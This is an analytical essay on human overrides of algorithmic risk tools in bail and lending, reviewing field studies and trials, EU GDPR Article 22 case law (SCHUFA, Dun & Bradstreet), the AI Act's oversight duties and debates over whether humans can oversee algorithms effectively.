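Pointing the officer to true facts may require less trust. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) studies algorithms that select which facts about a case to bring to the human's attention. It suggests, as a direction for future work, that this might still work when the human and the algorithm partly disagree, because the algorithm reveals facts without altering them. But a designer could still choose facts that favour one decision.

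A decision-maker could also consult several algorithms. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) considers AI advisers that each have different aims from the user, and assumes only that the user's interests are a weighted mix of theirs. Suppose a loan officer wants to approve loans above 0.6, while one adviser wants to approve those above 0.4 and another only those above 0.8. The officer's payoff is exactly the average of theirs, so the assumption holds. It would fail if the advisers' thresholds were 0.4 and 0.5, because no weighted mix of the two gives 0.6. A second opinion is therefore less promising when both tools come from companies that want more loans approved than the officer does.

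### When they deal with each other repeatedly

Over many loans, repayment records would reveal altered scores to the officer, but they would reveal nothing false in a recommendation. About 70% of the applicants marked "approve" will repay, exactly as they should if a threshold of 0.4 is applied honestly. The officer could work out the threshold from that rate, but would still not know which applicants had scores between 0.4 and 0.6.

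Repetition can also help a designer who has no formal way to commit. A broker who recommended everyone this month, for example, would have trouble persuading the officer next month. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention reputation as an informal kind of commitment, and Shishkin and colleagues cite several papers on whether repeated cheap talk can achieve the same results as commitment.

But the officer also gains some bargaining power. They could refuse every applicant until the lender showed them the scores. The lender would get nothing while this lasted and 0.16 per applicant if it gave in. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe a similar threat in cases where the sender always dislikes one of the decisions. If both sides can commit, the threat can force full disclosure.

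An officer who carries out the threat loses 0.06 on each applicant during the standoff and gains only 0.02 on each one afterwards, so it would take three applicants with scores to make up for each one refused without them. A loan officer whom the lender could replace is unlikely to try it. Judges are in a stronger position, because a county can't easily replace them, and together they could decline to follow its recommendations until they saw the scores.

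## Testing whether human overrides improve decisions

If the aim is accuracy, a judge's freedom to override a tool's advice is worth protecting only if overrides improve decisions. A judge who overrides the tool can be acting on a fact that the tool lacks, such as a threat to a witness, or repeating the mistakes that the tool was supposed to prevent. Court records alone can't show which happens more often, because of selective labels.

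Suppose an algorithm recommends detaining the riskiest 20 of 100 defendants. The judge also detains 20 people, but releases 10 whom the algorithm would have detained and detains 10 whom it would have released. The court can record that three of the 10 people released against the advice commit misconduct, but not how many of the 10 detained against the advice would have done so if released. If only one would have, the overrides caused two extra cases of misconduct, but if five would have, the overrides prevented two.

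Judges may know things about a defendant that the data lack. *Man and machine* points out that assuming the people in jail would have behaved like released people with the same scores ignores this information. If a judge detained someone with a low score because of a threat to a witness, that person was probably riskier than the score suggests.

### Three ways around selective labels

**Bounds.** Researchers can calculate the effect of the overrides for every possible number of detained people who would have committed misconduct if released. In the example, that number could be anywhere from 0 to 10 of the 10 people detained against the advice, so the effect could be anywhere from three extra cases to seven prevented. These bounds need almost no assumptions, but they are often too wide to be useful.

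**Comparing judges.** Many courts assign cases to judges almost at random, so each judge sees a similar mix of defendants. Suppose that judges who release 80% of low-scoring defendants see misconduct from 12% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see it from 13%. Researchers can extend this trend to a 100% release rate, which gives an estimate of 14% misconduct if a judge released every low-scoring defendant. The estimate is more reliable when some judges already release nearly all low-scoring defendants, because researchers then don't have to extrapolate far.

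**Randomising the advice.** A court can give the tool's report to the judge in a random half of cases. Apart from chance differences, both halves then contain the same share of people who would comply if released. Suppose that 50 of every 100 defendants are released and comply when the judge has no report, and 53 do when the judge has one. Without the report, those three extra people would have been in jail, so it prevented three needless detentions per 100 cases. In general,

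$$F_{\text{with}} - F_{\text{without}} = T_{\text{without}} - T_{\text{with}},$$

where $F$ is the share of defendants whom the judge needlessly detains and $T$ is the share who are released and comply. Nobody can observe either $F$, but the difference between them is known. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, use this result to measure whether advice reduces errors. It requires that the advice affect defendants only through the judge's decision, so judges shouldn't tell defendants what the tool recommended.

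A trial of this kind measures the effect of giving judges the advice. If judges ignored the report completely, researchers would find no effect, whether or not ignoring it was wise. To test the overrides, researchers also have to estimate what would have happened if the algorithm had decided alone.

### Sixty-two bail judges and their algorithm

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tested whether human overrides improve decisions by comparing judges. They used 37,855 cases from 2016 to 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic city, where 62 judges saw two risk scores, each from 1 to 6, and a recommendation to release or detain. The tool recommended detention for about 16% of defendants. Judges released 54% of those defendants and detained 12% of the people the tool recommended releasing.

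A judge may override a tool because they predict risk differently or because they prefer a different threshold. To separate these reasons, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, the benchmark was the estimated misconduct rate among the 85% with the lowest scores. A judge who differed from the algorithm only in the threshold would match this benchmark.

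About 90% of the judges did worse than the benchmark, and 10% did better. On average, overrides raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69% of the judges would have done better by choosing whom to release at random.

The 2.4-point estimate is fairly secure, with a margin of error of about one point either way. The comparison with random choice is much less certain, with a margin of about 28 points. The misconduct rate was 15.9% among the people whom judges released, but Angelova and colleagues estimate that it would have been 14.7% if judges had released everyone. That would mean the people whom judges detained were less likely, on average, to commit misconduct than those they released, but the estimate could easily be off by two points.

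All of these numbers depend on extrapolating beyond what any judge did. With simple bounds and no extrapolation, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0% to 98%. Extrapolating only as far as the most lenient judge, and using bounds for the rest, gave a share of at least 87%. The main result therefore doesn't seem to depend much on the extrapolation.

#### What the better judges did differently

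Angelova and colleagues couldn't reliably identify individual judges as better or worse than the algorithm, so they compared a group of judges who were likely to be worse than it with all the other judges. Experience, gender, race and political affiliation did not distinguish the two groups. Judges who had been police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

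Both groups used the facts behind the risk score in much the same way. They differed in how they used other information:

- The weaker judges were harsher on defendants who had no phone number or lived in another state, although neither fact said much about risk. They gave too little weight to warning signs that did, such as a pretrial officer's note that the defendant was a threat to others.
- They set money bail about 10 percentage points more often for defendants with the same risk score. The better judges more often required drug or alcohol treatment, or supervision.
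- After a hearing in which some other defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 points over their next four shifts. The better judges' rate barely changed.

In a survey, the weaker judges also said they gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better ones said they gave more to mental health, drug use and money. These findings fit the idea that private information helps only people who can tell which parts of it matter. It is less clear that training would improve weaker judges, because the findings come from comparing judges, not from an experiment.

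Requiring every judge to follow the algorithm would probably have reduced misconduct in this city, but it would also have stopped the best judges from improving on its recommendations.

### Randomised trials in Wisconsin and Utah

In Dane County, Wisconsin, court staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number ended in an even digit. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the experiment's first year, with 12 months of follow-up. It found that giving judges the PSA had little overall effect on their decisions or on defendants' behaviour. The PSA may have made judges more lenient with women and stricter with high-risk men, but it had no clear effect on racial differences.

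Judges' decisions matched the PSA's recommendation in 75.5% of cases when they saw it and in 69.9% of cases when they didn't. The advice therefore accounts for less than six percentage points of the agreement. Any court that reports only how often its judges follow a tool probably makes the tool look much more influential than it is.

The Utah trial, which Imai and colleagues used to illustrate their triage scores, was larger, with 9,855 first arrests. The PSA recommended release but the judge set cash bail in 52.7% of all cases without the PSA and 46.1% with it. Judges therefore released about 20% of the people whom the PSA recommended releasing when they couldn't see the recommendation, and 28% when they could, still overriding it most of the time.

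The published counts from both trials are enough for a rough calculation using Ben-Michael and colleagues' method. The table covers new arrests within one year in Dane County and within two years in Utah. "Released" means that the judge did not require cash bail.

| Per 100 cases | Dane County, no PSA | Dane County, PSA | Utah, no PSA | Utah, PSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 74.8 | 74.4 | 18.3 | 23.6 |
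| Released and rearrested | 22.4 | 21.3 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Released and not rearrested | 52.4 | 53.1 | 16.1 | 20.6 |

For every 100 cases in Utah, the PSA led judges to release about 4.5 more people who were not arrested again and 0.8 more who were. If a new arrest is as bad as needless cash bail, wrong decisions fell by nearly four per 100 cases, with a margin of error of about two. The change was an improvement unless a new arrest is more than about five times as bad. These figures leave out missed hearings, and including them could change the conclusion.

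In Dane County, wrong decisions fell by nearly two per 100 cases, but the margin of error is about seven. Ben-Michael and colleagues used a more refined version of the calculation and also found no significant improvement. *Man and machine* treats the trial as a sign that such tools have very modest effects. That may be right, but the trial was too small to rule out an improvement as large as Utah's.

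The two places also differed in whether the judges or the tool was stricter. Utah's judges were much stricter than the tool, which advised release in about 65% of cases, so following it more often meant setting bail less often. In Dane County, the tool was stricter than the judges. It recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while judges set it in only 25%, so the tool had less room to prevent needless bail.

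#### Would the PSA have done better alone?

The PSA never decided cases alone in Dane County, but its recommendation was on file for every case. If it had decided alone, the result would have been the same wherever the judge agreed with it. When the judge released someone against the PSA's advice, the records show what that person did. The outcome under the PSA is unknown only when the judge set cash bail and the PSA recommended release, which happened in 9.4% of cases where the judge did not receive the PSA report and 7.4% of cases where the judge did. The bounds are therefore much narrower than in many other settings.

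Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the PSA alone would have led to significantly more mistakes about missed hearings and new violent crimes than the judges made, mainly because it would have meant more needless bail. A language model they tested in place of the judges also did worse, but the test dates from 2024 and is weak evidence about current models.

Overrides made decisions better here, unlike in the mid-Atlantic city, but the two studies measure different things. Angelova and colleagues compared judge and algorithm at the same release rate. Ben-Michael and colleagues' main comparison used the PSA's actual recommendations, which had a stricter threshold than the judges', and counted both kinds of mistake equally. With that weighting, the right threshold is a 50% risk, and fewer than a third of the defendants in the trial missed court. Almost any rule that sets more cash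 bail will therefore look worse on that test, even if it ranks defendants well. The PSA's poor result may be due more to the county's thresholds than to the PSA's predictions.

### Overrides in New York City

New York City has a tool that predicts whether defendants will come to court. Researchers at John Jay College analysed 251,917 arraignments from 2021 to 2023, according to the Davis Vanguard article *Judges in NYC Overrule Pretrial Release Recommendations, Study Finds*.

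| Charge | Tool recommended release without conditions | Judges followed that advice |
|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 79% | 30% |
| Nonviolent felony | 77% | 51% |
| Misdemeanor | 92% | 83% |

Judges followed the tool's advice in 72% of nonviolent felony cases in the Bronx but in about 40% in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island. In violent felony cases, judges released 43% of white defendants without conditions, compared with 32% of Hispanic and 26% of Black defendants, although the tool recommended release for all three groups at similar rates.

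The researchers want judges to follow the tool more often. The differences between boroughs and racial groups are good reasons for concern, but because of selective labels, the override rates don't show that the overrides were mistakes. The best evidence of error is that judges often overrode the tool because of unstable housing or past warrants, factors the tool already included. This looks like the double-counting described earlier. But the researchers didn't observe hearings or ask judges for their reasons, and some judges may have had relevant information that the tool didn't include.

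### A slider for 428 lenders

Trials in court randomise the advice because judges must keep the final say. A private platform can instead randomise how easily people can override it. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) did this in *Machine + Man* with 428 firms that supply goods to other businesses on credit. The firms used a platform whose model gave each customer a credit score and a recommended credit limit. From November 30, 2018, a random half of the firms could move a slider to raise or lower that limit if they had information the model lacked.

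Both groups already departed from the model to some extent, so the trial compares more discretion with less. Many of the firms required a credit report before they approved a loan. The slider changed the limit on the report, which let employees depart from the model and still have the paperwork their firm required. Firms with the slider increased their departures from the recommended limits by 18% more than the others did. They moved credit between customers without lending more in total.

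Over the next two months, late payments fell by 13% more at firms with the slider. The gain came almost entirely from customers that were private companies with no social media accounts. The extra discretion made no detectable difference for public companies or for private ones with social media, presumably because the model had enough information about them without human input.

Discretion made payment records worse among customers whom several suppliers were competing for. Some of this may have been deliberate, because orders also grew by 68% more at the firms with the slider than at the others. A lender may knowingly accept late payments to win a customer, and in a test that counts only late payments, that decision would look like a mistake. But 68% is a surprisingly large effect for a new control on a web page, and Costello and colleagues couldn't trace it to particular customers.

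The trial largely avoids selective labels. Most customers still received some credit, so the researchers could see whether those customers paid. The researchers also measured each firm's whole portfolio instead of only the overridden cases. But two months is a short period for judging credit decisions, and the researchers hadn't registered in advance which groups of customers they would compare, though existing theory guided their choice. Costello served on the platform's advisory board.

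### Chinese loan officers who overrode refusals

The small-business lender in Zhejiang brought back its loan officers in 2023 partly because its AI was rejecting too many applicants. A cap on interest rates had stopped the lender from charging risky borrowers more. Officers now receive the AI's recommendation, interview the applicant for about half an hour and make the final decision. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studies about 18,500 loans that the officers approved in 2024. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of them.

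The officers lent more than the AI recommended, at lower interest rates and for longer. On average, their changes reduced profit by about 0.5% of the loan amount. The typical change made almost no difference, and 52% of the changes increased profit, but a few very bad loans pulled down the average.

| Circumstance | Difference in the officer's contribution to profit, as a share of the loan |
|---|---|
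| Officer noted that the borrower's family would help | +0.9 points |
| Officer and borrower came from the same hometown | −1.1 points |
| Borrower also had loans from other lenders | −1.4 points |
| Officer approved the loan in the last working hour on a Friday | −0.6 points |

The table suggests that interviews gave officers useful information, but that favouritism, haste and complicated cases could cancel out its value. In July 2024 the company began basing half of each officer's evaluation on defaults. Afterwards, information from interviews added more to profit and hometown ties did less damage, but fatigue did more damage, perhaps because officers were trying harder. Other things may have changed at the same time, so this before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than a trial.

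When the AI recommended refusal, Chen and colleagues compared the officer's loan with a loan on the terms the AI would have set if it had approved the applicant, rather than with no loan. The 0.5% therefore mainly measures the effect of the amounts and interest rates that officers chose, not of their decisions to override refusals. Chen and colleagues also checked their results using the average interest rate on other recent loans, but that still does not show what the lender would have earned by following the AI. They could not observe applicants whom officers refused, so wrongly turning away good borrowers would not lower an officer's measured performance.

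### When officers can see the algorithm's reasons

Overrides may also improve if people can tell when an algorithm is likely to be wrong. Tian Lu tested this in a field experiment described in *The Power of Disagreement*. Only some of the loan evaluators could see the main reasons for the algorithm's recommendation.

In an interview for Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu said that seeing the reasons made evaluators' disagreements more accurate but not much more frequent. They intervened more when the reasons seemed to contradict one another. As a result, they refused fewer people who would have repaid, without approving many more who defaulted. Too much disagreement made decisions worse. Lu did not give effect sizes in the interview, so the result is more useful as a suggestion about design than as a measure of how much overrides help.

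Another field experiment, at a large microloan company in Asia, had a similar result. Lu and Zhang, in *1 + 1 > 2?*, found that evaluators made the best decisions when they had both a lot of information about the applicant and an explanation from the machine. The combination also reduced gender bias. These explanations were honest, unlike those Li and Yin generated to push people towards a chosen answer. An organisation that relies on explanations therefore has to make sure they accurately describe the model.

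### Why overrides seem to work better in some kinds of lending

The clearest gains from human discretion in lending were limited to customers about whom the algorithm knew little. Chen and colleagues also cite a study of car loans by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams in which machines outperformed human underwriters, partly because the underwriters had an incentive to offer low prices to win business. This evidence doesn't show that loan officers are generally better than judges at correcting algorithms.

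Private information is probably the main reason for those gains. A supplier deals with its customers regularly and may hear about a delayed order or a new contract long before it appears in any database. In the mid-Atlantic city, by contrast, judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, and those few pages contained most of what they knew beyond the score. Dane County's judges sometimes heard from defense lawyers about a defendant's job and family, which may have helped them.

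Lenders also get better feedback. The firms in the slider trial reported every month which customers had paid. A bail judge may never learn what happened to a defendant, because a different judge often handles the next arrest. Judges hear mostly about releases that went badly, which may explain why a single violent case changed some judges' decisions for days.

Finally, a lender loses money on a bad loan and can reward its officers for avoiding one, but this works only if the rewards are well designed. The Zhejiang company displayed each officer's progress on a large screen, and officers who had approved fewer loans than their colleagues made less profitable changes. A judge who fears blame, by contrast, has an incentive to detain defendants whether or not detention is justified.

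A lender can also make small corrections to an algorithm's decisions. A supplier with slight doubts about a customer can cut the credit limit by 10%, and the customer's payments will show whether the doubts were reasonable. A judge can sometimes add supervision or lower the bail, but the choice between jail and release is binary.

### What a count of correct decisions omits

*Man and machine* uses the term "omitted payoff" for anything that a decision-maker legitimately cares about but a researcher does not measure. When judges sentence someone, for example, they consider deterrence and what punishment the person deserves, as well as the risk of reoffending. A sentence that looks too harsh or too lenient for that risk alone may be right on those other grounds.

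Bail should be an easier case because the law often limits what judges may consider, but a count of mistakes still gives two days in jail the same weight as two months. It also ignores mercy as a reason for release. Suppose a judge correctly estimates that a defendant has a 40% chance of missing court and releases them anyway so that they can be with a dying parent. If the defendant then misses court, the decision counts as an error. Whether it was one depends on the law and on how much weight a court should give to compassion.

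In the mid-Atlantic city, the law allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so they had no power to show this kind of mercy. To check whether the judges simply cared more about serious crime than about missed hearings, Angelova and colleagues also weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, and 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. About a third of the judges produced smaller racial gaps than the algorithm among people with the same risk, but these tended to be the more accurate judges, so the less accurate ones were not giving up accuracy for fairness.

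### Is the algorithm the right yardstick?

Some critics would object to measuring judges against a risk score at all, partly because a high risk doesn't mean bail will help. Imai and colleagues' triage scores are based on the same idea. Suppose a judge releases a high-risk defendant because bail would not change that person's behaviour. If the defendant is rearrested, the override counts as a mistake, although bail would not have prevented the arrest. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their method, and removing it would require stronger assumptions.

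The law may also require judges to consider facts that the tool leaves out. Wisconsin judges must consider a defendant's ties to the community, which the PSA does not measure. A judge there who always followed the recommendation might make fewer prediction errors in some years, but would not be complying with the statute.

These objections are strongest against studies that treat the tool's recommendation as the correct answer or every override as a failure. They are weaker against Angelova and colleagues, who judged both the judges and the algorithm by what defendants did, in a city where the law made misconduct the only relevant question. They also compared judges with random choice, which doesn't use the algorithm as the standard. If most judges really did worse than chance at the same release rate, it would be hard to defend their overrides by criticising the tool.

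How often a judge agrees with the tool is a much worse measure, although it is the easiest to collect. In the mid-Atlantic city, how often judges overrode the algorithm was not significantly related to how well they decided, so a court would learn almost nothing about which judges decide well by ranking them on how often they followed the recommendation.

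## Legal duties when a score or threshold shapes the decision

Under EU law, a high rate of agreement with an algorithm can determine who is considered to have made the decision, though it is weak evidence of whether people decide well. If a lender refuses nearly everyone with a low score, a court may treat the score itself as the decision, even though an employee signed the refusal. The applicant then has a right to an explanation, and often to a human review.

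EU rules don't bind US courts or lenders serving US customers. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B require lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin sentencing case, limits how far judges may rely on risk scores. Complying with the EU rules does not guarantee compliance with these US requirements.

### Who legally made the decision

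SCHUFA is a German company that supplies credit scores to banks and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to erase some that she believed was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

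The data protection authority in the state of Hesse sided with SCHUFA. OQ appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) to interpret the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

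The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, divides this into three conditions:

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the judges read it broadly enough to cover the calculation of someone's creditworthiness.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring did.
3. The effect must be legal or similarly significant. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low, so the score met this condition too.

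The CJEU's first step, treating the score as the decision, matters most. If the decision were instead the bank's answer to the applicant, the bank could point to an employee who took part in it. No human took part in calculating the score, so the employee is irrelevant to the second condition. The employee's behaviour matters only to the third, as evidence of how much the score affects the applicant. A commentary on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog (2023) also identifies the first condition as the difficult one.

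The CJEU was worried that applicants could be left without an explanation when one company calculates a score and another uses it. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score. The bank couldn't explain it either, because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated it.

Article 22 therefore prohibits this kind of scoring unless the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law that includes safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. The prohibition applies even if no applicant complains. A German provision on scoring might provide that legal authorisation, but the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that the provision was valid, since it regulates the use of scores and not their calculation. According to the law firm Michalsons, the case went back to Wiesbaden for a decision on that point.

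### When staff nearly always follow a threshold

A lender that buys scores from a credit agency and refuses almost everyone below a threshold is in much the same position as the banks in the SCHUFA case. The agency's score is then an automated decision, and the agency can produce it only if an exception in the GDPR applies.

The law is less certain when the lender calculates the score itself. In *Crediting Humans*, a study of human involvement in consumer lending, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) read the judgment broadly, so that a process still counts as solely automated if an employee merely accepts the system's recommendation. But the CJEU ruled only on the agency's score and left open whether the bank's own refusal was also an automated decision. Part of the court's reasoning also fits an in-house score poorly, because a lender that built the model can explain it.

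But the judges also wanted to stop companies from getting around Article 22, which would be easy if having an employee click "confirm" were enough to avoid it. A lender whose staff only confirm what its own model recommends should probably assume that Article 22 applies.

The judgment shows which cases to count when deciding what "almost all cases" means, though it gives no percentage. Lenders would not normally report those cases. Suppose two lenders each receive 1,000 applications, of which 300 score below the threshold.

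| | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, among 300 below the threshold | 297 (99%) | 210 (70%) |
| Approved, among 700 above the threshold | 490 (70%) | 690 (99%) |
| Decisions that match the threshold | 79% | 90% |

Lender A's staff override the threshold about twice as often as lender B's, but almost entirely to refuse people with good scores. An applicant with a low score therefore has practically no chance of approval. This makes lender A closer to the facts of the SCHUFA case, even though its higher override rate makes its staff look more independent.

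A 99% refusal rate doesn't prove that the score caused the refusals. Staff might have refused the same people after reading their files, just as judges in Dane County often agreed with a PSA recommendation they hadn't seen. Lender A could test this by hiding the score from staff in a random sample of low-scoring applications. If staff approved 20% without the score and 1% with it, the score would be decisive for many of these applicants. If they approved 1% either way, the lender could argue that its staff weren't relying on the score. The CJEU didn't have to consider this argument, because it took the Wiesbaden court's findings about the banks as given.

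Replacing a score with a recommendation probably wouldn't take a lender outside Article 22, because the test depends on the effect on the applicant, not the form of the output. The change could even make Article 22 more likely to apply. In Dreyfuss and Hoong's study, loan specialists went against the AI less often when they saw only whether an applicant was above or below the threshold. Choosing a display because staff will follow it may improve a lender's decisions, but it also weakens the lender's claim that staff make those decisions.

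### Proposals to change Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. According to AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, the Commission wanted to move away from the general ban on fully automated decisions and make such decisions easier. AK Europa opposed the change.

The Council of the EU, where member state governments negotiate, was more cautious. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed an early Council text that appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22.

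A later draft from the Council of the EU (2026), dated May, still covered the exception for contracts, which requires a lender to show that an automated decision is necessary. Under the draft's explanatory text, the fact that a loan officer could make the decision instead would not stop the lender from automating it. If several automated methods worked equally well, the lender should use the least intrusive one.

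This would remove one reason for keeping an employee in the process for show. A lender could automate openly, and the existing safeguards would still require it to offer human review to anyone who asked. That seems more honest than having an employee confirm every refusal, but lenders could also more easily remove employees who do exercise judgment.

The member states agreed on their negotiating position on October 21, the date of the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The next day, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations on the final text could begin only after the European Parliament had settled its own position. The proposed GDPR changes were therefore not yet law, and lenders still had to follow Article 22 as the CJEU had interpreted it.

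### What a refused applicant must be told

Once a score counts as an automated decision, the person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU explained what this means in February 2025, in a case about the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because of the company's automated assessment.

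The customer, known as CK, had particular reason to be suspicious because the information Dun & Bradstreet sent her suggested that her credit was very good, but the profile behind the refusal indicated that she couldn't be relied on to pay 10 euros a month.

An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought CK should receive enough information to check the calculation. That meant her data, the formula, the value she received for each factor and the exact ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to see a list of scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers.

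The CJEU chose a different standard, holding that people have a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand it. But a company can't refuse to explain a model because it is complicated.

One acceptable method might be to tell the person how far a change in their data would have changed the result. For the 23-year-old shoplifter, for instance, being a year younger would have changed the recommendation to cash bail. (The GDPR would not govern that case even in Europe, where a separate directive covers data that criminal justice authorities process.)

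#### Is "score below threshold" a good enough reason?

Suppose a lender requires an 80% chance of repayment and an applicant scores 76%. The table applies the CJEU's standard to four possible explanations.

| Explanation | Probably enough? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Your score was below our threshold" | No | It doesn't identify the data |
| "We used your income, debts and payment history" | No | It doesn't show how the data affected the result |
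| The complete formula and its weights | No | Most applicants couldn't understand it |
| "We used your income, debts and payment history. Without last year's two missed payments, your score would have been 83%, above our threshold of 80%" | Yes, if true | It identifies the data and shows what made the difference |

Adding the numbers to the first explanation ("your score was 76% and we require 80%") would tell the applicant how close they were. They still wouldn't know what had lowered the score, so they couldn't tell whether there had been a mistake. If the applicant had never missed the two payments, only the last explanation would make them likely to notice the error and object.

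A problem remains when one company calculates the score and another sets the threshold. Suppose the credit agency tells the applicant that paying off a credit card would raise the score from 76% to 79%. The score would change, but the lender would still refuse the application. The CJEU describes the result that needs explaining as one "such as a credit profile", so an agency could perhaps comply without mentioning any lender's threshold. A useful explanation would have to combine information from both companies.

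The last explanation could also be false for a lender whose staff use their own judgment. If a loan officer refused the applicant because a local employer was about to close, a score of 83% would not have changed the outcome. For the applicant to understand the refusal, the lender would also have to give the officer's reason.

#### Altered scores and trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet said the favourable result it sent to CK came from giving her data "equal weighting". The CJEU held that if the profile used against her was different, the company had to explain how it had reached that profile and why the two differed.

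The same principle should apply to an altered score. If a lender shows its loan officer 94% instead of the model's 80%, explaining only the 80% would omit a procedure that the lender "actually applied". If Article 22 covers the decision, the lender would have to disclose the adjustment, which would make this kind of steering much harder to hide, at least from applicants who ask.

Companies can still invoke trade secrecy, as SCHUFA did, but they can't use it to refuse every request. They must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides how much the applicant may see. The CJEU also rejected an Austrian provision that normally denied access if it would reveal a trade secret.

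An applicant therefore has the right to understand the decision and to check their own data, but not necessarily to recalculate the score. If the explanation is false, as the Austrian court suspected in CK's case, the applicant may need a regulator or a judge to find out.

### What the human must be able to do

The GDPR and the EU's AI Act put the human at different points in the process. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a lender that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. This review can come after an automated refusal. To serve its purpose, the reviewer needs the power to change the outcome and enough information about the case to use that power.

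The AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, as quoted in *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025), oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, whether they arise from the intended use or from reasonably foreseeable misuse. It seems foreseeable that some employees will approve whatever the system recommends, so an oversight plan that assumes every employee will read every file carefully would be hard to defend.

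According to Leaseurope, which represents the European leasing industry, the high-risk category includes systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of "natural persons" or establish their credit scores, except systems that detect financial fraud. This entry would not apply to a model that scores only companies, and many of the customers in the slider trial were companies. A lender probably couldn't avoid the entry by replacing a score with "approve" or "refuse", because the entry covers any evaluation of a person's creditworthiness.

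These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amendment moved the date for credit assessment to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review. The amendment also clarifies who can benefit from a separate grace period, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas. It took effect on July 27. By then, the Commission had published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

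The GDPR's rules on automated decisions and explanations already apply to European lenders, although the AI Act's oversight duty has been postponed and is still a year away.

#### Giving reasons for an override

Another way to regulate the human's role is to require decision-makers to justify departing from the recommendation. Kentucky's 2011 bail law required this of judges, but they could give just "flight risk" as the reason.

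"Flight risk" is a poor reason for a judge to give, because Kentucky's risk bands already measured it in part. The judge may be counting the same facts twice, and a later reader can't tell whether that happened. A more useful rule would require the judge to cite a fact that the tool lacked, or to explain why a fact it included matters more than usual in this case. For example, someone could check the statement that a defendant "missed court because he was in custody in another county."

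If decision-makers have to explain only their overrides, following the recommendation is easier. A legislature may want this, as Kentucky's did. But if the aim is independent judgment, the rule should require them to give a short reason whether they follow the recommendation or override it, at least in a random sample of cases. Fannie Mae's requirement that lenders document every approval and refusal is closer to this.

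### Can people do what oversight rules expect of them?

In the best-known objection to these rules, Green argued in 2022 that people can't perform the oversight the law expects of them. In the passage that Kandikatla and Radeljić quote, Green adds that oversight policies make governments' use of faulty algorithms look legitimate without fixing the algorithms. Green would shift the main responsibility from individuals to institutions.

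The evidence on bail gives considerable support to the first part of this argument. Most judges in the mid-Atlantic city had full authority to override the tool and made worse predictions than it did. Züger and colleagues list several reasons why a person in this position might fail, including workload, stress, fatigue and skills that fade as the system does more of the work. They also warn about companies that add a human mainly so that someone can take the blame, a practice closely related to accountability laundering.

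Kandikatla and Radeljić defend human oversight, but they argue that it should depend on how risky the system is and that overseers should be trained and have the authority to challenge the system. This is sensible but doesn't fully answer Green's objection, because judges already have the authority to reject a risk score, and training people to question an algorithm doesn't teach them to recognize when it is wrong.

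Catching errors is only one reason to involve a human. Züger and colleagues cite nine roles listed by the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, which also include protecting people's dignity, justifying decisions and taking responsibility for them. They add handling special cases, based on their own research on lending. An applicant may reasonably want to explain a missed payment to a person, even if that person predicts repayment no better than the model.

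The GDPR's right to contest a decision also avoids part of the problem, because it doesn't require anyone to find the errors unaided. The applicant can supply facts that the model lacked, and human discretion in lending has worked best when it drew on such facts. Suppose an officer has 15 hours to review 300 refusals. Reviewing all of them allows three minutes each, barely enough to read the file. If 30 applicants object, the officer can spend half an hour on each and hear their side. Züger and colleagues point out that the European Commission has called human intervention in every decision "neither possible nor desirable".

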